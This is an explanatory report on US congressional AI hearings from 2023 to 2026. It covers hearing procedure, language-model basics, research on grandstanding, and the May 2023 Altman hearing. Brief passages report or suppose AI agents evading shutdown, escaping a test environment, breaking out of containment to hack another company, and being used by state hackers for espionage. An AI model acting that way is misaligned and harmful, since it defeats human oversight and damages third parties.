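# What US congressional hearings on frontier AI revealed about members' understanding, 2023 to 2026

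## How congressional hearings work and what members were asked to understand

At a congressional hearing, a committee of the US Senate or House of Representatives takes testimony from witnesses and questions them, normally in public. Between May 2023 and December 2026, committees in both chambers questioned AI company executives, researchers, former employees, bereaved parents and officials about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The transcripts are the fullest public record of what senators and representatives understood about the technology while they were deciding whether to regulate it. Ban, Park and You, in *Hearings on the Hill*, describe members of Congress as politicians rather than experts, and much of what a member says at a hearing comes from other people. Interpreting the transcripts therefore requires some knowledge of hearing procedure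 and of the technology, which changed a great deal between the first hearing and the last.

### Who calls a hearing and who testifies

The chair of a committee or subcommittee, a member of the majority party, decides whether to hold a hearing. In the Senate, staff usually start the process with a memorandum to the chair. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), the memorandum sets out the hearing's scope, possible witnesses, expected outcome and any political considerations.

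The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) divides hearings into four types. Legislative hearings gather material for bills, including bills not yet written. Oversight hearings review how the executive branch carries out policy, investigative hearings look into alleged wrongdoing by officials or private parties, and Senate confirmation hearings examine presidential nominees. The types overlap, chairs have wide latitude in running them, and committees don't have to produce a bill afterwards.

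Nobody can testify without an invitation. Staff identify candidates and often interview them first. The Congressional Research Service notes that a committee may look for a range of views or invite only people who share one. Senate rules let the minority party call its own witnesses on at least one day, but senators seldom invoke the rule formally because the two sides usually agree on a list. Most people accept an invitation because a hearing is a good platform. If someone refuses, a standing committee can issue a subpoena, which is a legal order to appear. Committees sometimes invite celebrities to testify to attract coverage.

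### Inside the hearing room

The chair and the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party on the committee, usually open with statements that staff helped prepare. Witnesses then give a short oral version of the written testimony they have already filed. Members take turns asking questions, either alternating between the parties by seniority or in order of arrival.

House rules guarantee each member five minutes with each witness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015). A House committee can also set aside up to an hour for longer questioning, split equally between the parties, and can let its staff ask questions. The Senate has no chamber-wide limit, but several of its committees set their own, often five minutes.

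Five minutes is very little time to question witnesses. *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record of the 16 May 2023 hearing with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, lists thirteen senators as present and three witnesses. One round of five minutes per senator, including answers, would last 65 minutes. A witness who talks at length can use up most of a member's turn, and a follow-up (an unprepared question that responds to what the witness has just said) takes time the member had set aside for something else.

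Staff produce most of the prepared material for hearings. They assemble briefing books that may contain a chronology, summaries of the testimony, relevant articles and suggested questions. The Congressional Research Service says committee staff often draft the questions members use. A scripted question, meaning one prepared in advance, may reflect months of work by a member who knows the subject or an aide's work the night before, and the transcript does not show which.

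Some committees put witnesses under oath. The Judiciary Committee does so by custom, while most others rarely do it at legislative hearings.

After a hearing, members can send a witness written questions, called questions for the record, which the witness answers in writing. Four senators sent such questions to Altman in 2023, including Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who is not listed as present at the hearing. Written answers give a company time to check its facts and its lawyers time to remove anything risky.

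The printed record can also be a poor guide to what members read. The 2023 volume includes ten submissions from outside groups and individuals, including a report of more than 1,200 pages. Senate committees must post a transcript or recording of a public hearing within 21 business days, but the corrected official volume may take much longer. Until then, journalists rely on rush transcripts that contain errors.

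### Roundtables, briefings and letters

Hearings are only one way Congress gathers information. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) describes informal methods, such as staff calls and voluntary briefings, as the "unseen but predominant" part of congressional investigations.

A roundtable has no fixed sequence of testimony and timed questions, so participants have more room to pursue a point. It may leave no transcript. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a series of similar forums on AI in late 2023 that excluded the press from the discussions. In a closed briefing, officials or company staff inform members or their aides in private, sometimes about classified matters. Members do not need a security clearance for classified material but their aides do, so a member can learn things that the aides who write the questions do not know.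 Public hearings alone will not show what members learned in roundtables and briefings.

A letter takes less work than a hearing or a subpoena. Any member can write to a company with questions and a deadline, but a member acting alone generally cannot compel a reply, because subpoena power belongs to committees and the chairs they authorise. The House report *Activities of the Committee on Oversight and Accountability* (2025) lists 141 hearings, more than 50 subpoenas and nearly 700 investigative letters for the 2023–24 Congress, or about five letters for every hearing.

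### How a language model works

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers start with a neural network, a web of simple calculations whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the network estimate the probability of each possible next token. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability. When the estimate is poor, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the network picks up grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, although no engineer programmed these in.

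A second stage of training turns the predictor into an assistant. People rate its answers, or software checks them where possible, as with mathematics and computer code, and the training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. Developers also use this stage to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. But the method rewards whatever scores well, which may differ from what the developers wanted.

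A computer runs the finished model by feeding in the user's text, selecting a next token from the model's probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Recent "reasoning" models write out long intermediate steps before they answer.

Much of the policy argument follows from these mechanics. Engineers cannot inspect a model and find the rule behind a particular answer. A model asked to explain an answer generates more text, which may not match what happened inside it. The model is a file of numbers, which a thief can copy. If the owner publishes the file, the model becomes open-weight, and anyone can run or change it. A competitor without the file can still try distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

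Compute is the processing power used to train and run models, and specialised chips supply most of it. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Compute appeals to lawmakers who want something they can measure, because governments can count chips and estimate operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. US export controls also limit compute, by restricting sales of advanced chips and related technology to certain countries. However, compute is only a rough guide to a model's ability, because better training methods can produce a more capable model with the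 same chips.

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats. An agent with access to files, passwords or the internet can act on an error before anybody looks, whereas a chatbot's error appears on a screen where a person may catch it.

The remaining terms concern where AI development may lead. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, but definitions vary, and that alone can lead two witnesses to give different dates for it. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Some researchers expect automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, to shorten the time between AGI and superintelligence.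 Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. This does not require the system to be conscious or malicious. An agent trained to finish its task might evade a shutdown because a shutdown would leave the task undone.

This report treats each of these ideas as understood when a member uses it correctly, misunderstood when a member uses it wrongly, and ignored by the committee when no member raises it.

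### The hearings and the models of the day

These judgments depend on the date. In May 2023 a senator could reasonably treat AI as a program that answers questions in a chat window. By October 2026, *I Want My OTA* (2026), Kate Kohn's essay for the Federation of American Scientists, was citing a model that had broken out of containment and hacked a rival company.

| Date | Hearing or sessions | What leading models could do |
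|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee, with Sam Altman | OpenAI's GPT-4, two months old, wrote essays and short programs but often invented facts |
| 25 July and 12 September 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee, on rules for AI | GPT-4 still led; Anthropic's Claude 2 could take in about 75,000 words at once |
| 17 September 2024 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee, with former AI company insiders | OpenAI's o1-preview, five days old, reasoned through hard mathematics and science problems before answering |
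| 8 May 2025 | Senate Commerce Committee, on computing power, energy and chips | OpenAI's o3 searched the web and ran code as part of its reasoning |
| 2025 to 2026 | Several committees, on DeepSeek, distillation and chip exports | DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model of January 2025, came close to OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests |
| 25 June 2025 | House select committee on China, on AGI and loss of control | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 could work on a programming task for hours |
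| 16 September 2025 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee, on chatbot harms to teenagers | Experimental OpenAI and Google models had reached gold-medal scores on that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad problems |
| September 2025 to June 2026 | House sessions on AI capabilities and cyberattacks | By November 2025, Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign |
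| September 2026 | Senate hearing on AI agents that hacked other systems | Agents could escape a test environment and break into another company's systems |

### Where Congress gets technical advice

Congress worried about relying on experts who had a stake in the outcome long before AI. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees took advice on scientific programmes from the same scientists who had conceived them and would spend the money. Congress responded in 1972 by creating the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* traces the office's history. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, sat on OTA's board, and committee chairs could request studies. Over more than two decades it produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other products.

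Critics found the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) slow, sometimes biased and too similar to other agencies. Congress stopped funding it in 1995, during a wider drive to shrink government, but never repealed the law that created it. Congress could therefore, in principle, bring the OTA back by funding it again. The House tried in 2019, including $6 million for the office in its version of a spending bill, but the final act left the money out.

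Other bodies give members some help with technical subjects. The Congressional Research Service answers confidential requests from any member but makes no policy recommendations. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, produced 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019 and then set up a dedicated science and technology team, which it planned to expand from 49 analysts to 140. The TechCongress fellowship programme places technologists in members' offices.

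Companies also offer help. The Federation of American Scientists reported that lobbyists for large AI firms were circulating draft bills in 2026. One draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. An office without a technical adviser would struggle to judge whether that threshold was sensible. The Federation has an interest in pointing out this weakness because it campaigns for a revived OTA, but some members describe it too. In *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, a statement from Rep. Don Beyer's office dated 29 October 2026, Representative Bill Foster said that Congress had for years been inadequately prepared for complex technical issues. Representative Sean Casten, who is confident about energy technology,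 said he lacked the same expertise in cybersecurity.

The two were announcing a bill, H.R. 10946, to rebuild the OTA as a Congressional Office of Technology. To address the old complaint about speed, the office would have to reply to questions within two weeks. Scientists on leave from universities or industry could join its staff for up to a year. Will (2026) reported in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* that the sponsors had about two months left on the congressional calendar to pass the bill. It specified no funding. The most recent request for such an office was $6 million, compared with the $21.3 million the OTA received in its last full year.

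## What a question at a hearing can and cannot show about a member's beliefs

Few members have described the limits of their knowledge as plainly as Sean Casten did. For the others, the main public evidence is what they said and asked at hearings, and it is easy to read too much into it. A member can read out an excellent question without understanding it, or ask an elementary one so that viewers hear the answer. A member who never mentions a risk may have run out of time. Political scientists have analysed millions of statements from hearings, mostly to learn when members perform for an audience, whom they invite to testify and how party affects what they ask. These studies do not test whether members were right about the subject of the hearing.

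### Who wrote the question

Staff draft many of the questions, so a good one may show only that the office employs someone who knows the subject, and the member's apparent command of AI could disappear when that person leaves. *Expertise Acquisition in Congress* (Fong, Lowande and Rauh, 2023) treats expertise as something aides acquire on the job. The study matched congressional employment records with attendance at training sessions run by three non-profit organisations, and found that aides were more likely to acquire expertise when their jobs were secure.

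By 2026 a chatbot, rather than the member or an aide, might have written a member's question, even one put to an executive of the company that made the chatbot. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post investigation based on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staff, describes a subcommittee that used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the members' questions. House guidance forbids staff to let a chatbot finalise legislation, but the restrictions listed in the article do not mention hearing questions. Using AI this way usually leaves no trace, though Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office once filed an amendment summary that still contained the words "Claude responded".

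When a member chooses to use part of a five-minute turn on a scripted question, that still suggests the office considers the subject important. A follow-up is better evidence of understanding because it depends on what the witness has just said. It isn't conclusive, since aides sitting behind members can pass them notes, and a script may anticipate the witness's answers.

Elementary questions are harder to interpret because the transcript doesn't show why a member asked them. A senator who asks the head of an AI company what a language model is may not know. Or the senator may already know and want a plain explanation for viewers, or want the company to commit to a description it cannot later disown.

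A member's silence on a topic has even more possible explanations than a question does. A colleague may already have asked about it, the member may have learned the answer in a closed briefing and be unable to discuss it, or the member may have decided to send the question in writing after the hearing.

### Who grandstands, and why

Grandstanding means using hearing time to send a political message instead of seeking information. The main attempt to measure it is *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021), by the political scientist Ju Yeon Park. Park collected transcripts of 12,820 House committee hearings from 1997 to 2016, containing 1,026,677 statements by committee members.

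She began by having online workers compare 3,000 paragraphs, two at a time, and choose the one that sounded more like grandstanding. She defined grandstanding as praising or denouncing a person or institution, taking a position on a policy, or asking a question meant to embarrass or attack a witness. Describing a situation objectively, or asking a witness for facts or an expert opinion, counted as the opposite. Of the 387 workers who volunteered, 169 passed the qualifying test and made 30,000 comparisons, so that each paragraph appeared in 20.

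A statistical model then turned these choices into scores. In the version that Park (2023), in *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding*, sets out, the probability that worker k picks paragraph j over paragraph i is:

exp(bₖ(aⱼ − aᵢ)) / (1 + exp(bₖ(aⱼ − aᵢ)))

If a worker's reliability parameter is 1 and one paragraph scores one unit higher for grandstanding than another, the worker should pick the higher-scoring paragraph about 73% of the time. Park trained several machine-learning models to predict the scores from the words in each paragraph, then combined the best of them to score every statement from 0 to 100. On 300 paragraphs held back from training, the predictions correlated with the human scores at 0.70. The predictions are accurate enough to find patterns across thousands of statements, but too imprecise to settle an argument about any single statement.

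Park found that members grandstand more when they have less power to make policy. The same member's grandstanding score was about 0.6 points higher in the minority than in the majority under divided government, and about 1.3 points higher when the majority party also held the presidency. Among 564 members who sat on both powerful committees, such as Appropriations, and other committees, statements averaged 47.9 on the powerful ones and 45.4 on the others. Among 758 members who sat on both a foreign affairs or national security committee and another committee, the averages were 46.6 and 44.6, respectively. Committee chairs, who have the most influence over what happens next, scored lower than other members.

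Republicans held both chambers and the presidency from January 2025, so Park's findings suggest slightly more grandstanding from Democrats in AI hearings after that date. Grandstanding may also be more common in hearings that present AI as a contest with China than in hearings about technical standards. But the differences are a point or two on a 100-point scale, far too small to justify dismissing a question because of who asked it.

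The type of hearing also matters. In a 2024 article about their paper *The politics of problems versus solutions*, Lewallen, Park and Theriault compared hearings about a problem with hearings about a proposed solution or how an existing policy was working. Problem hearings scored about 0.65 points higher than hearings on proposed solutions and 1.4 points higher than hearings on existing policies. Science and technology hearings had the lowest average of any subject, but the data end in 2016, and the article suggests that this average may be changing as arguments about social media become more political. Many of the AI hearings were about problems for which no bill was yet under consideration.

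### What members gain from it

Members have an electoral reason to grandstand. In her 2023 study, Park compared each representative's grandstanding scores across two-year Congresses. A ten-point rise went with a gain of about 0.7 percentage points in vote share at the next election. The relationship was positive in hearings where many members spoke, which are the most likely to attract reporters, and negative in hearings where fewer spoke.

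Park found that grandstanding was related to votes but not to contributions from political action committees, the organisations through which companies, unions and other groups give money to candidates. Those committees gave more to members who were effective at passing laws, which had no measurable effect on votes. Park calls her findings correlational. Something her statistical controls missed might explain why members who grandstand more also win more votes.

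Newer evidence complicates the electoral explanation. Jacob, Lelkes and Westwood (2026), in *Entrepreneurs of conflict*, used a language model to find personal insults in 2.2 million public statements from the 2023–24 Congress. Members who insulted people often received much more media coverage, but they did not win by larger margins or raise more money. This suggests that some members may want attention for its own sake. It does not refute Park, because the study covers floor speeches, press releases, newsletters and social media posts, and personal insults are a narrower category than grandstanding.

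We can't tell from either motive whether a member understands the subject, and a hostile question can be well informed. For *Information and Confrontation in Legislative Oversight*, Eldes, Fong and Lowande asked congressional staff to judge how much information exchanges between members and witnesses produced and how confrontational they were. Members of the president's party were less confrontational than their colleagues but drew out about the same amount of information, which is why the two qualities need to be measured separately.

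### Who gets to answer

The questions members can sensibly ask depend partly on who is testifying. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, covers 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. Executive branch officials made up about 25% of witnesses. Just under 9% came from corporations, about 8.5% came from think tanks and universities combined, and under 3% were private citizens.

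Committees invited more officials and researchers to hearings with no bill attached, and more unions, trade associations and membership groups to hearings on a bill. Ban and colleagues take this to mean that committees look for expertise while their position is still open, and for signs of support or opposition once a chair has a bill to promote. They also found that committees invited relatively fewer executive-branch officials when the other party held the presidency.

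Their data also show that closing the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 led the committees that had relied most on information produced inside Congress to invite far fewer technical and scientific witnesses. These committees did not turn to outside scientists to replace the advice they had lost, probably because a committee needs some expertise of its own to know which scientist to call.

The choice of witnesses affects what a hearing transcript can show about members' understanding of AI. If a committee invites three company executives and no security researcher, members have fewer chances to show what they know about the theft of model weights. If a witness explains the problem in written testimony, a member can repeat that explanation in a question an hour later.

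Ban and colleagues also tried to measure what witnesses contribute by counting words associated with analysis in House testimony from 1997 to 2016. Officials and researchers used the most. In a typical testimony of about 1,900 words, an official used roughly 32 more of these words than a private citizen. The count is a reasonable guide to style, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because a false statement can also contain words like "data" and "estimate".

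*Scientists in Congress*, which Ban, Park and You presented at a 2026 conference, uses hearing transcripts from 1997 to 2018 to examine how members treated witnesses from universities and think tanks. Members of both parties grandstanded more when questioning these witnesses, especially those from think tanks and at hearings on polarised issues. Republicans grandstanded more and engaged less analytically than Democrats, particularly with university scholars. Members whose constituents had less formal education also grandstanded more towards researchers. If the pattern holds for AI, members may have some of their poorest exchanges with the witnesses who could teach them the most, and those exchanges would make members look less informed than they are.

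### How much of a question comes from party

A member may also be repeating their party's way of talking about a subject. Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025) tested how visible this is in *C-QUERI*. They split the transcripts of 16,130 House and Senate hearings, from the Congresses that began between 2003 and 2021, into more than 3.3 million utterances and used software to pick out questions and answers. They then trained BERT, an early language model, to guess from a question's text whether a Republican or a Democrat had asked it.

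Without speakers' names, the model guessed the speaker's party correctly 59% of the time. Always guessing the party with more questions would have been right about 52% of the time, so the wording added seven or eight percentage points. When the researchers left the names in, accuracy rose to 92%, because a speaker's name is strong evidence of party.

The average hides large differences between committees:

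| Committee | Accuracy | Always guessing the larger party | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' Affairs (both chambers) | 61.0% | 50.3% | +10.7 |
| House Energy and Commerce | 64.5% | 54.8% | +9.7 |
| Judiciary (both chambers) | 62.5% | 55.2% | +7.4 |
| House Oversight | 72.5% | 70.2% | +2.3 |
| Senate Commerce | 61.0% | 60.5% | +0.4 |
| House Ways and Means | 64.7% | 66.5% | −1.8 |

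House Oversight has the highest accuracy in the table, but almost entirely because one party asked most of the questions. The Judiciary committees and Senate Commerce all held major AI hearings, but questions differed noticeably by party in the Judiciary committees and hardly at all in Senate Commerce. Rudra and colleagues suggest that party differences in questions are clearest on issues the parties describe differently, which are not necessarily the issues they fight over most.

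The software recognised only 291 of 379 real questions in a hand-checked sample. More importantly, the model cannot determine whether a partisan phrase comes from a party memo or a sincere belief. A question can also sound partisan but rest on correct facts.

### What nobody has measured

None of this research measures members' factual understanding. In one invented example, a senator politely asks an executive how the company's chatbot finds the right answer among the ones stored inside it. Park's workers would probably have classed this as information-seeking, but the question is mistaken because a language model does not look up stored answers. In another invented example, a senator tells the executive that it is a disgrace to sell a product whose own engineers cannot explain why it gives a particular answer. This is grandstanding, but the senator's description of the technology is fair.

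The raters judged paragraphs of 50 to 120 words in random pairs, without seeing the answer that came before, so they could not recognise a follow-up. They therefore could not have checked for understanding even if Park had asked them to. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) likewise instructs raters to judge single paragraphs from longer speeches.

The same gap exists for committee reports. In *Partisan Knowledge Claims in Congressional Oversight*, Lowande and Weiss sorted the claims in three decades of these reports into findings, evaluations, predictions and recommendations, and observed that little is known about how accurate the reports are. Judging accuracy requires comparing each statement with what experts knew at the time, which is slow and takes knowledge of both the subject and Congress. The large datasets also end too early to cover these hearings: Park's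 ends in 2016, Ban and colleagues' ends in 2018, and Rudra and colleagues used transcripts available by April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes it possible to compare a script, a follow-up and a silence. Every number in this example is invented. Suppose that, before the hearing, there is a 30% chance that a member understands a given topic. Then:

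chance of understanding, given the evidence = 0.3u / (0.3u + 0.7n)

Here u is the chance of seeing the evidence if the member understands the topic, and n is the chance of seeing it if the member does not.

| Evidence | u | n | Revised chance that the member understands |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prepared question turns out to be sound | 0.8 | 0.5 | 41% |
| The member asks a sound follow-up when an answer invites one | 0.5 | 0.1 | 68% |
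| The member never raises the topic | 0.8 | 0.95 | 27% |

Each row describes a separate situation and starts again from 30%. Suppose 30 of 100 members understand the topic. If all 100 read out a prepared question, 24 of those 30 will read a sound one, but so will 35 of the other 70. Of the 59 members who read a sound question, 24, or about 41%, understand the topic. If all 100 instead have an opening for a follow-up, 15 of the 30 and only 7 of the 70 will ask a sound one, so 15 of those 22, or about 68%, understand the topic. Silence barely changes the estimate because most members would be silent on most topics whatever they knew.

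How much a scripted question shows about a member's understanding depends heavily on how good the help is. Better preparation improves hearings, but it makes the questions weaker evidence of what members understand. If chatbots and better briefings raised from 0.5 to 0.75 the chance that a member who does not understand the topic asks a sound question, the same question would raise the estimated chance that the member understands it only to about 31%.

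The same formula applies to clumsy questions. If 20% of members who understand a topic and 30% of those who don't would ask an elementary question about it, such a question lowers the estimated chance that the member understands the topic from 30% to about 22%. If 5% of members who understand and 25% of those who don't would say something plainly false, a false statement lowers that chance from 30% to about 8%. An error is much stronger evidence than a naive question because members have little reason to make one on purpose.

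Even a whole committee's silence on a topic is weak evidence that its members don't understand it. If thirteen members, the number of senators present when Altman testified in May 2023, each behaved independently as in the table, all of them would be silent on the topic in about 27% of hearings. If none of them understood it, the figure would be about 51%. Real members are not independent, since they share staff, witnesses and a chair who decides what the hearing is about, and this makes a shared silence even harder to interpret.

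### Rules for the three verdicts

As the example shows, the verdicts "grasped", "misread" and "ignored" need different standards of evidence. Each is judged by what was publicly known on the day of the hearing.

**Grasped** means that a member used an idea correctly in public. The question or statement has to depend on what the idea means, because anyone can read the words "recursive self-improvement" from a page. A sound scripted question can qualify, but it is only weak evidence that the member understands the idea. A follow-up that identifies a gap in an answer is much stronger evidence, as is correct use of the same idea at several hearings. Tone does not affect the verdict, since a grandstanding statement can be accurate.

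The label **Misread** requires a specific error, such as a false statement or a question that makes sense only under a false assumption. An elementary question doesn't qualify, and neither does a forecast that later proved wrong if informed people shared it at the time. Simplification counts as an error only if it changes the conclusion. If the judgment depends on exact wording, the official transcript or a recording has to confirm it. A member who accepts a correction and then uses the idea correctly has grasped it by the end of the hearing.

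**Ignored** applies only to committees, not to individual members. A committee ignored a topic if it was relevant to the hearing and publicly known at the time, but no member raised it, either at the hearing or in a written question afterwards. This is more serious if a witness brought the topic up and no member pursued it, because members then had a clear opportunity to do so. Even then, the label only describes how the committee used its time, so it doesn't show what its members knew.

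### Whether private belief matters

One could object that a member's private understanding is beside the point. Even if an aide wrote the question and the member reading it doesn't understand it, it can oblige a chief executive to give an answer that reporters and regulators will quote for years. Members can also vote sensibly on subjects they have not mastered. In *Expertise, Networks, and Interpersonal Influence in Congress*, Fong studied legislators who gained new expertise by joining new committees mid-session. He estimated that taking cues from trusted, better-informed colleagues, including those in the other party, accounts for a substantial proportion of all voting decisions.

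The objection is right about public words, which is why the verdicts apply to what members said. It is less convincing as a reason to ignore understanding. Cue-taking works only if some of the colleagues giving the cues know the subject, and a polished script can make a member look like a better guide than he or she is. Members also have to act without scripts, such as when a colleague proposes a new definition during negotiations over a bill, or when a witness at a hearing doesn't answer the question. An executive asked how a company tests its models before release can talk at length about how it monitors them after release. A member who understands the difference can ask again, while one with only the script will probably move on.

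## The May 2023 Senate hearing with Sam Altman

On 16 May 2023, the Senate Judiciary Committee's technology subcommittee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI for nearly three hours. It was his first testimony to Congress, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He testified alongside Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor who had founded AI companies and was a well-known critic of the technology, and Christina Montgomery, who oversaw privacy and AI ethics at IBM. According to the committee's official transcript, all thirteen senators who attended asked questions, in seven-minute rounds with several chances to follow up.

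### The cloned voice

Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, the chair, began by playing a recording that imitated his voice. Software trained on his floor speeches had produced the voice, and ChatGPT had written the words. He then asked what would have happened if the recording had endorsed Ukraine's surrender. The demonstration illustrated a real risk. Eight months later, an automated phone call in a cloned version of President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary.

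Blumenthal had also asked ChatGPT why it chose its themes. It replied with a flattering summary of his record on consumer protection, and he called this "apparent reasoning" impressive. The word "apparent" suggests that Blumenthal, or whoever drafted the line, knew that a model's explanation of its own answer can be unreliable.

### Altman's warning and the question about jobs

The clearest misunderstanding of the day came in Blumenthal's first turn asking questions. He quoted Altman as saying that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had the effect on jobs in mind, and said that job losses were his own biggest nightmare. He then asked what Altman's biggest nightmare was.

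The warning Blumenthal quoted came from a 2015 blog post by Altman about human extinction. The post argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could threaten them without wishing them harm, because almost any goal could lead it to take resources they depend on. Blumenthal misread the warning as being about jobs, although he said only that Altman "may" have meant that. The quoted words are about humanity's survival, and the post was public before the hearing.

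Altman did not correct him. He answered about employment, saying that GPT-4 was a tool and not a creature, that it was good at tasks rather than whole jobs, and that future jobs would be better. Marcus told the subcommittee that unemployment was probably not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had yet to say what was. VentureBeat noted at the time that another witness had to point this out. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world" and that this could happen in many ways, but he named none of them. Blumenthal thanked him, and the questioning passed to Josh Hawley of Missouri, the ranking member.

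Within a week of the hearing, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues published a post on how to govern superintelligence. On 30 May he signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He might have said the same under oath if a senator had asked what kind of harm he had in mind.

Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal came back to the subject and asked Marcus how soon self-aware AI might arrive. Marcus said he had no idea, but that AI capable of much more self-improvement could be two years away or twenty. Blumenthal did not pursue self-improvement, though it was the more useful topic because a system could escape human control without being self-aware. He said the danger from more capable systems might be closer than many people realized. This was much closer to what Altman had meant than Blumenthal's earlier mention of jobs, and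 Blumenthal spent more time on such dangers in later hearings.

### Predicting opinion and influencing elections

Hawley said he was trying to understand what language models could do. He had brought a recent paper by researchers at MIT and Google, who had adapted a language model to the news that particular groups consume and used it to predict how those groups would answer surveys. He summarised the paper correctly and asked what would happen if campaigns or foreign governments used such predictions to change how people vote.

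Hawley reasoned that if a model can predict a group's survey answers, it can also change them, but changing them is harder. Marcus gave better evidence for the concern, citing an unpublished study in which people's views shifted after they used an opinionated language model. Altman agreed that persuasion and one-to-one disinformation were among his greatest concerns. Hawley then asked about a model trained on the personal data that social media companies hold, which might learn exactly what grabs each user's attention. This was a sensible question that built on what the witnesses had just told him. He understood the risk of manipulation, though he overstated what the paper had shown.

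Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota described a test in which her staff asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington. The tweet it wrote directed voters to an invented address, 1234 Elm Street. Altman replied that OpenAI's models refused some requests and that the company could detect a user who generated such tweets in bulk. His answer addressed deliberate abuse, but Klobuchar's example showed that a model can mislead voters when nobody intends it to. She noted that other companies' systems would also produce fake election information, then moved on to newspapers.

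### Social media and liability

Ten of the thirteen senators brought up social media, counting Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who described its business model without naming it. Blumenthal said in his opening statement that Congress had failed to act on social media in time and now had to act on AI before the harm was done. Dick Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full committee, drew the same comparison by citing Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. He regretted the leeway the law had given them.

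Durbin also called the hearing historic because he could not recall large companies pleading with senators to regulate them. But MediaWell pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had also called for more regulation at his first congressional hearing, in 2018. Durbin had questioned him there.

The comparison worked well for liability. Marcus pointed out that a platform reproduces what other people write, while a chatbot generates the text itself. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina asked Altman whether someone harmed by ChatGPT could sue OpenAI. Altman said this was beyond his legal expertise, so Graham rephrased the question twice, until Altman agreed that companies should bear clear responsibility and that OpenAI was not claiming Section 230's protection. Hawley proposed a federal law guaranteeing injured people the right to sue. Marcus objected that lawsuits can take a decade and that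 nobody yet knew whether Section 230 covered generative AI. Hawley replied that Congress could easily say it did not, and a month later he and Blumenthal introduced a bill saying so.

Altman resisted the comparison with social media. He told Klobuchar that ChatGPT was a "single-player experience" and that false content still needed social media to spread. He told both Hawley and Ossoff that OpenAI didn't sell advertising and, because it was short of chips, didn't want people to use its products more. When Cory Booker of New Jersey asked whether OpenAI would ever carry advertisements, Altman said he "wouldn't say never". OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in early 2026.

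Ossoff was the only senator who asked at the hearing how children used the product. He warned Altman to get well ahead of the issue, and Durbin followed up in writing. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) answered that users under 18 needed a parent's consent and that OpenAI trained its systems to refuse to generate suicidal or self-harm content. Both senators had identified a danger that bereaved parents testified about before another Judiciary subcommittee in September 2025.

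The comparison was less useful for understanding what a model might do on its own. It led senators to ask what AI would say to people and who would be liable when it was wrong, but gave them no reason to ask whether a developer could lose control of a model.

### Altman's licensing proposal

Altman told the subcommittee that the government might require licences and tests for models "above a threshold of capabilities". A company would have to meet safety standards before releasing such a model, independent experts would audit the model, and a new agency could revoke the licence. Less capable models, including most open-source ones, would face lighter rules. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) uses the phrase "licensing or registration". No senator asked which he meant, though the government could refuse a licence but might only be notified of a model under registration.

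Graham liked the idea. He said nobody can just decide to build a nuclear power station, and asked whether "these tools" should need a licence too. Altman said yes and began a sentence with "We think any", but Graham cut in before he could say which models the licence would cover. Peter Welch of Vermont later went further, saying that nobody should build an AI system without a licence. Altman called this a great analogy, although minutes earlier he had warned Welch against burdening small companies. Both senators understood what a licence does, but without the threshold the rule becomes a different policy, one that applies to a student's spam filter as well as to GPT-4.

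Mazie Hirono of Hawaii questioned Altman's licensing proposal, saying she could not picture a scheme broad enough for the technology. When Altman replied that the law should require labels on generated images, she pointed out that this didn't need a licensing scheme. Altman conceded the point and said he wanted licences for later systems, on the way to AGI. This was a clearer statement of the proposal than anyone before her had obtained. She also saw that IBM's preference for regulating uses instead of the technology would be difficult to apply, because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud.

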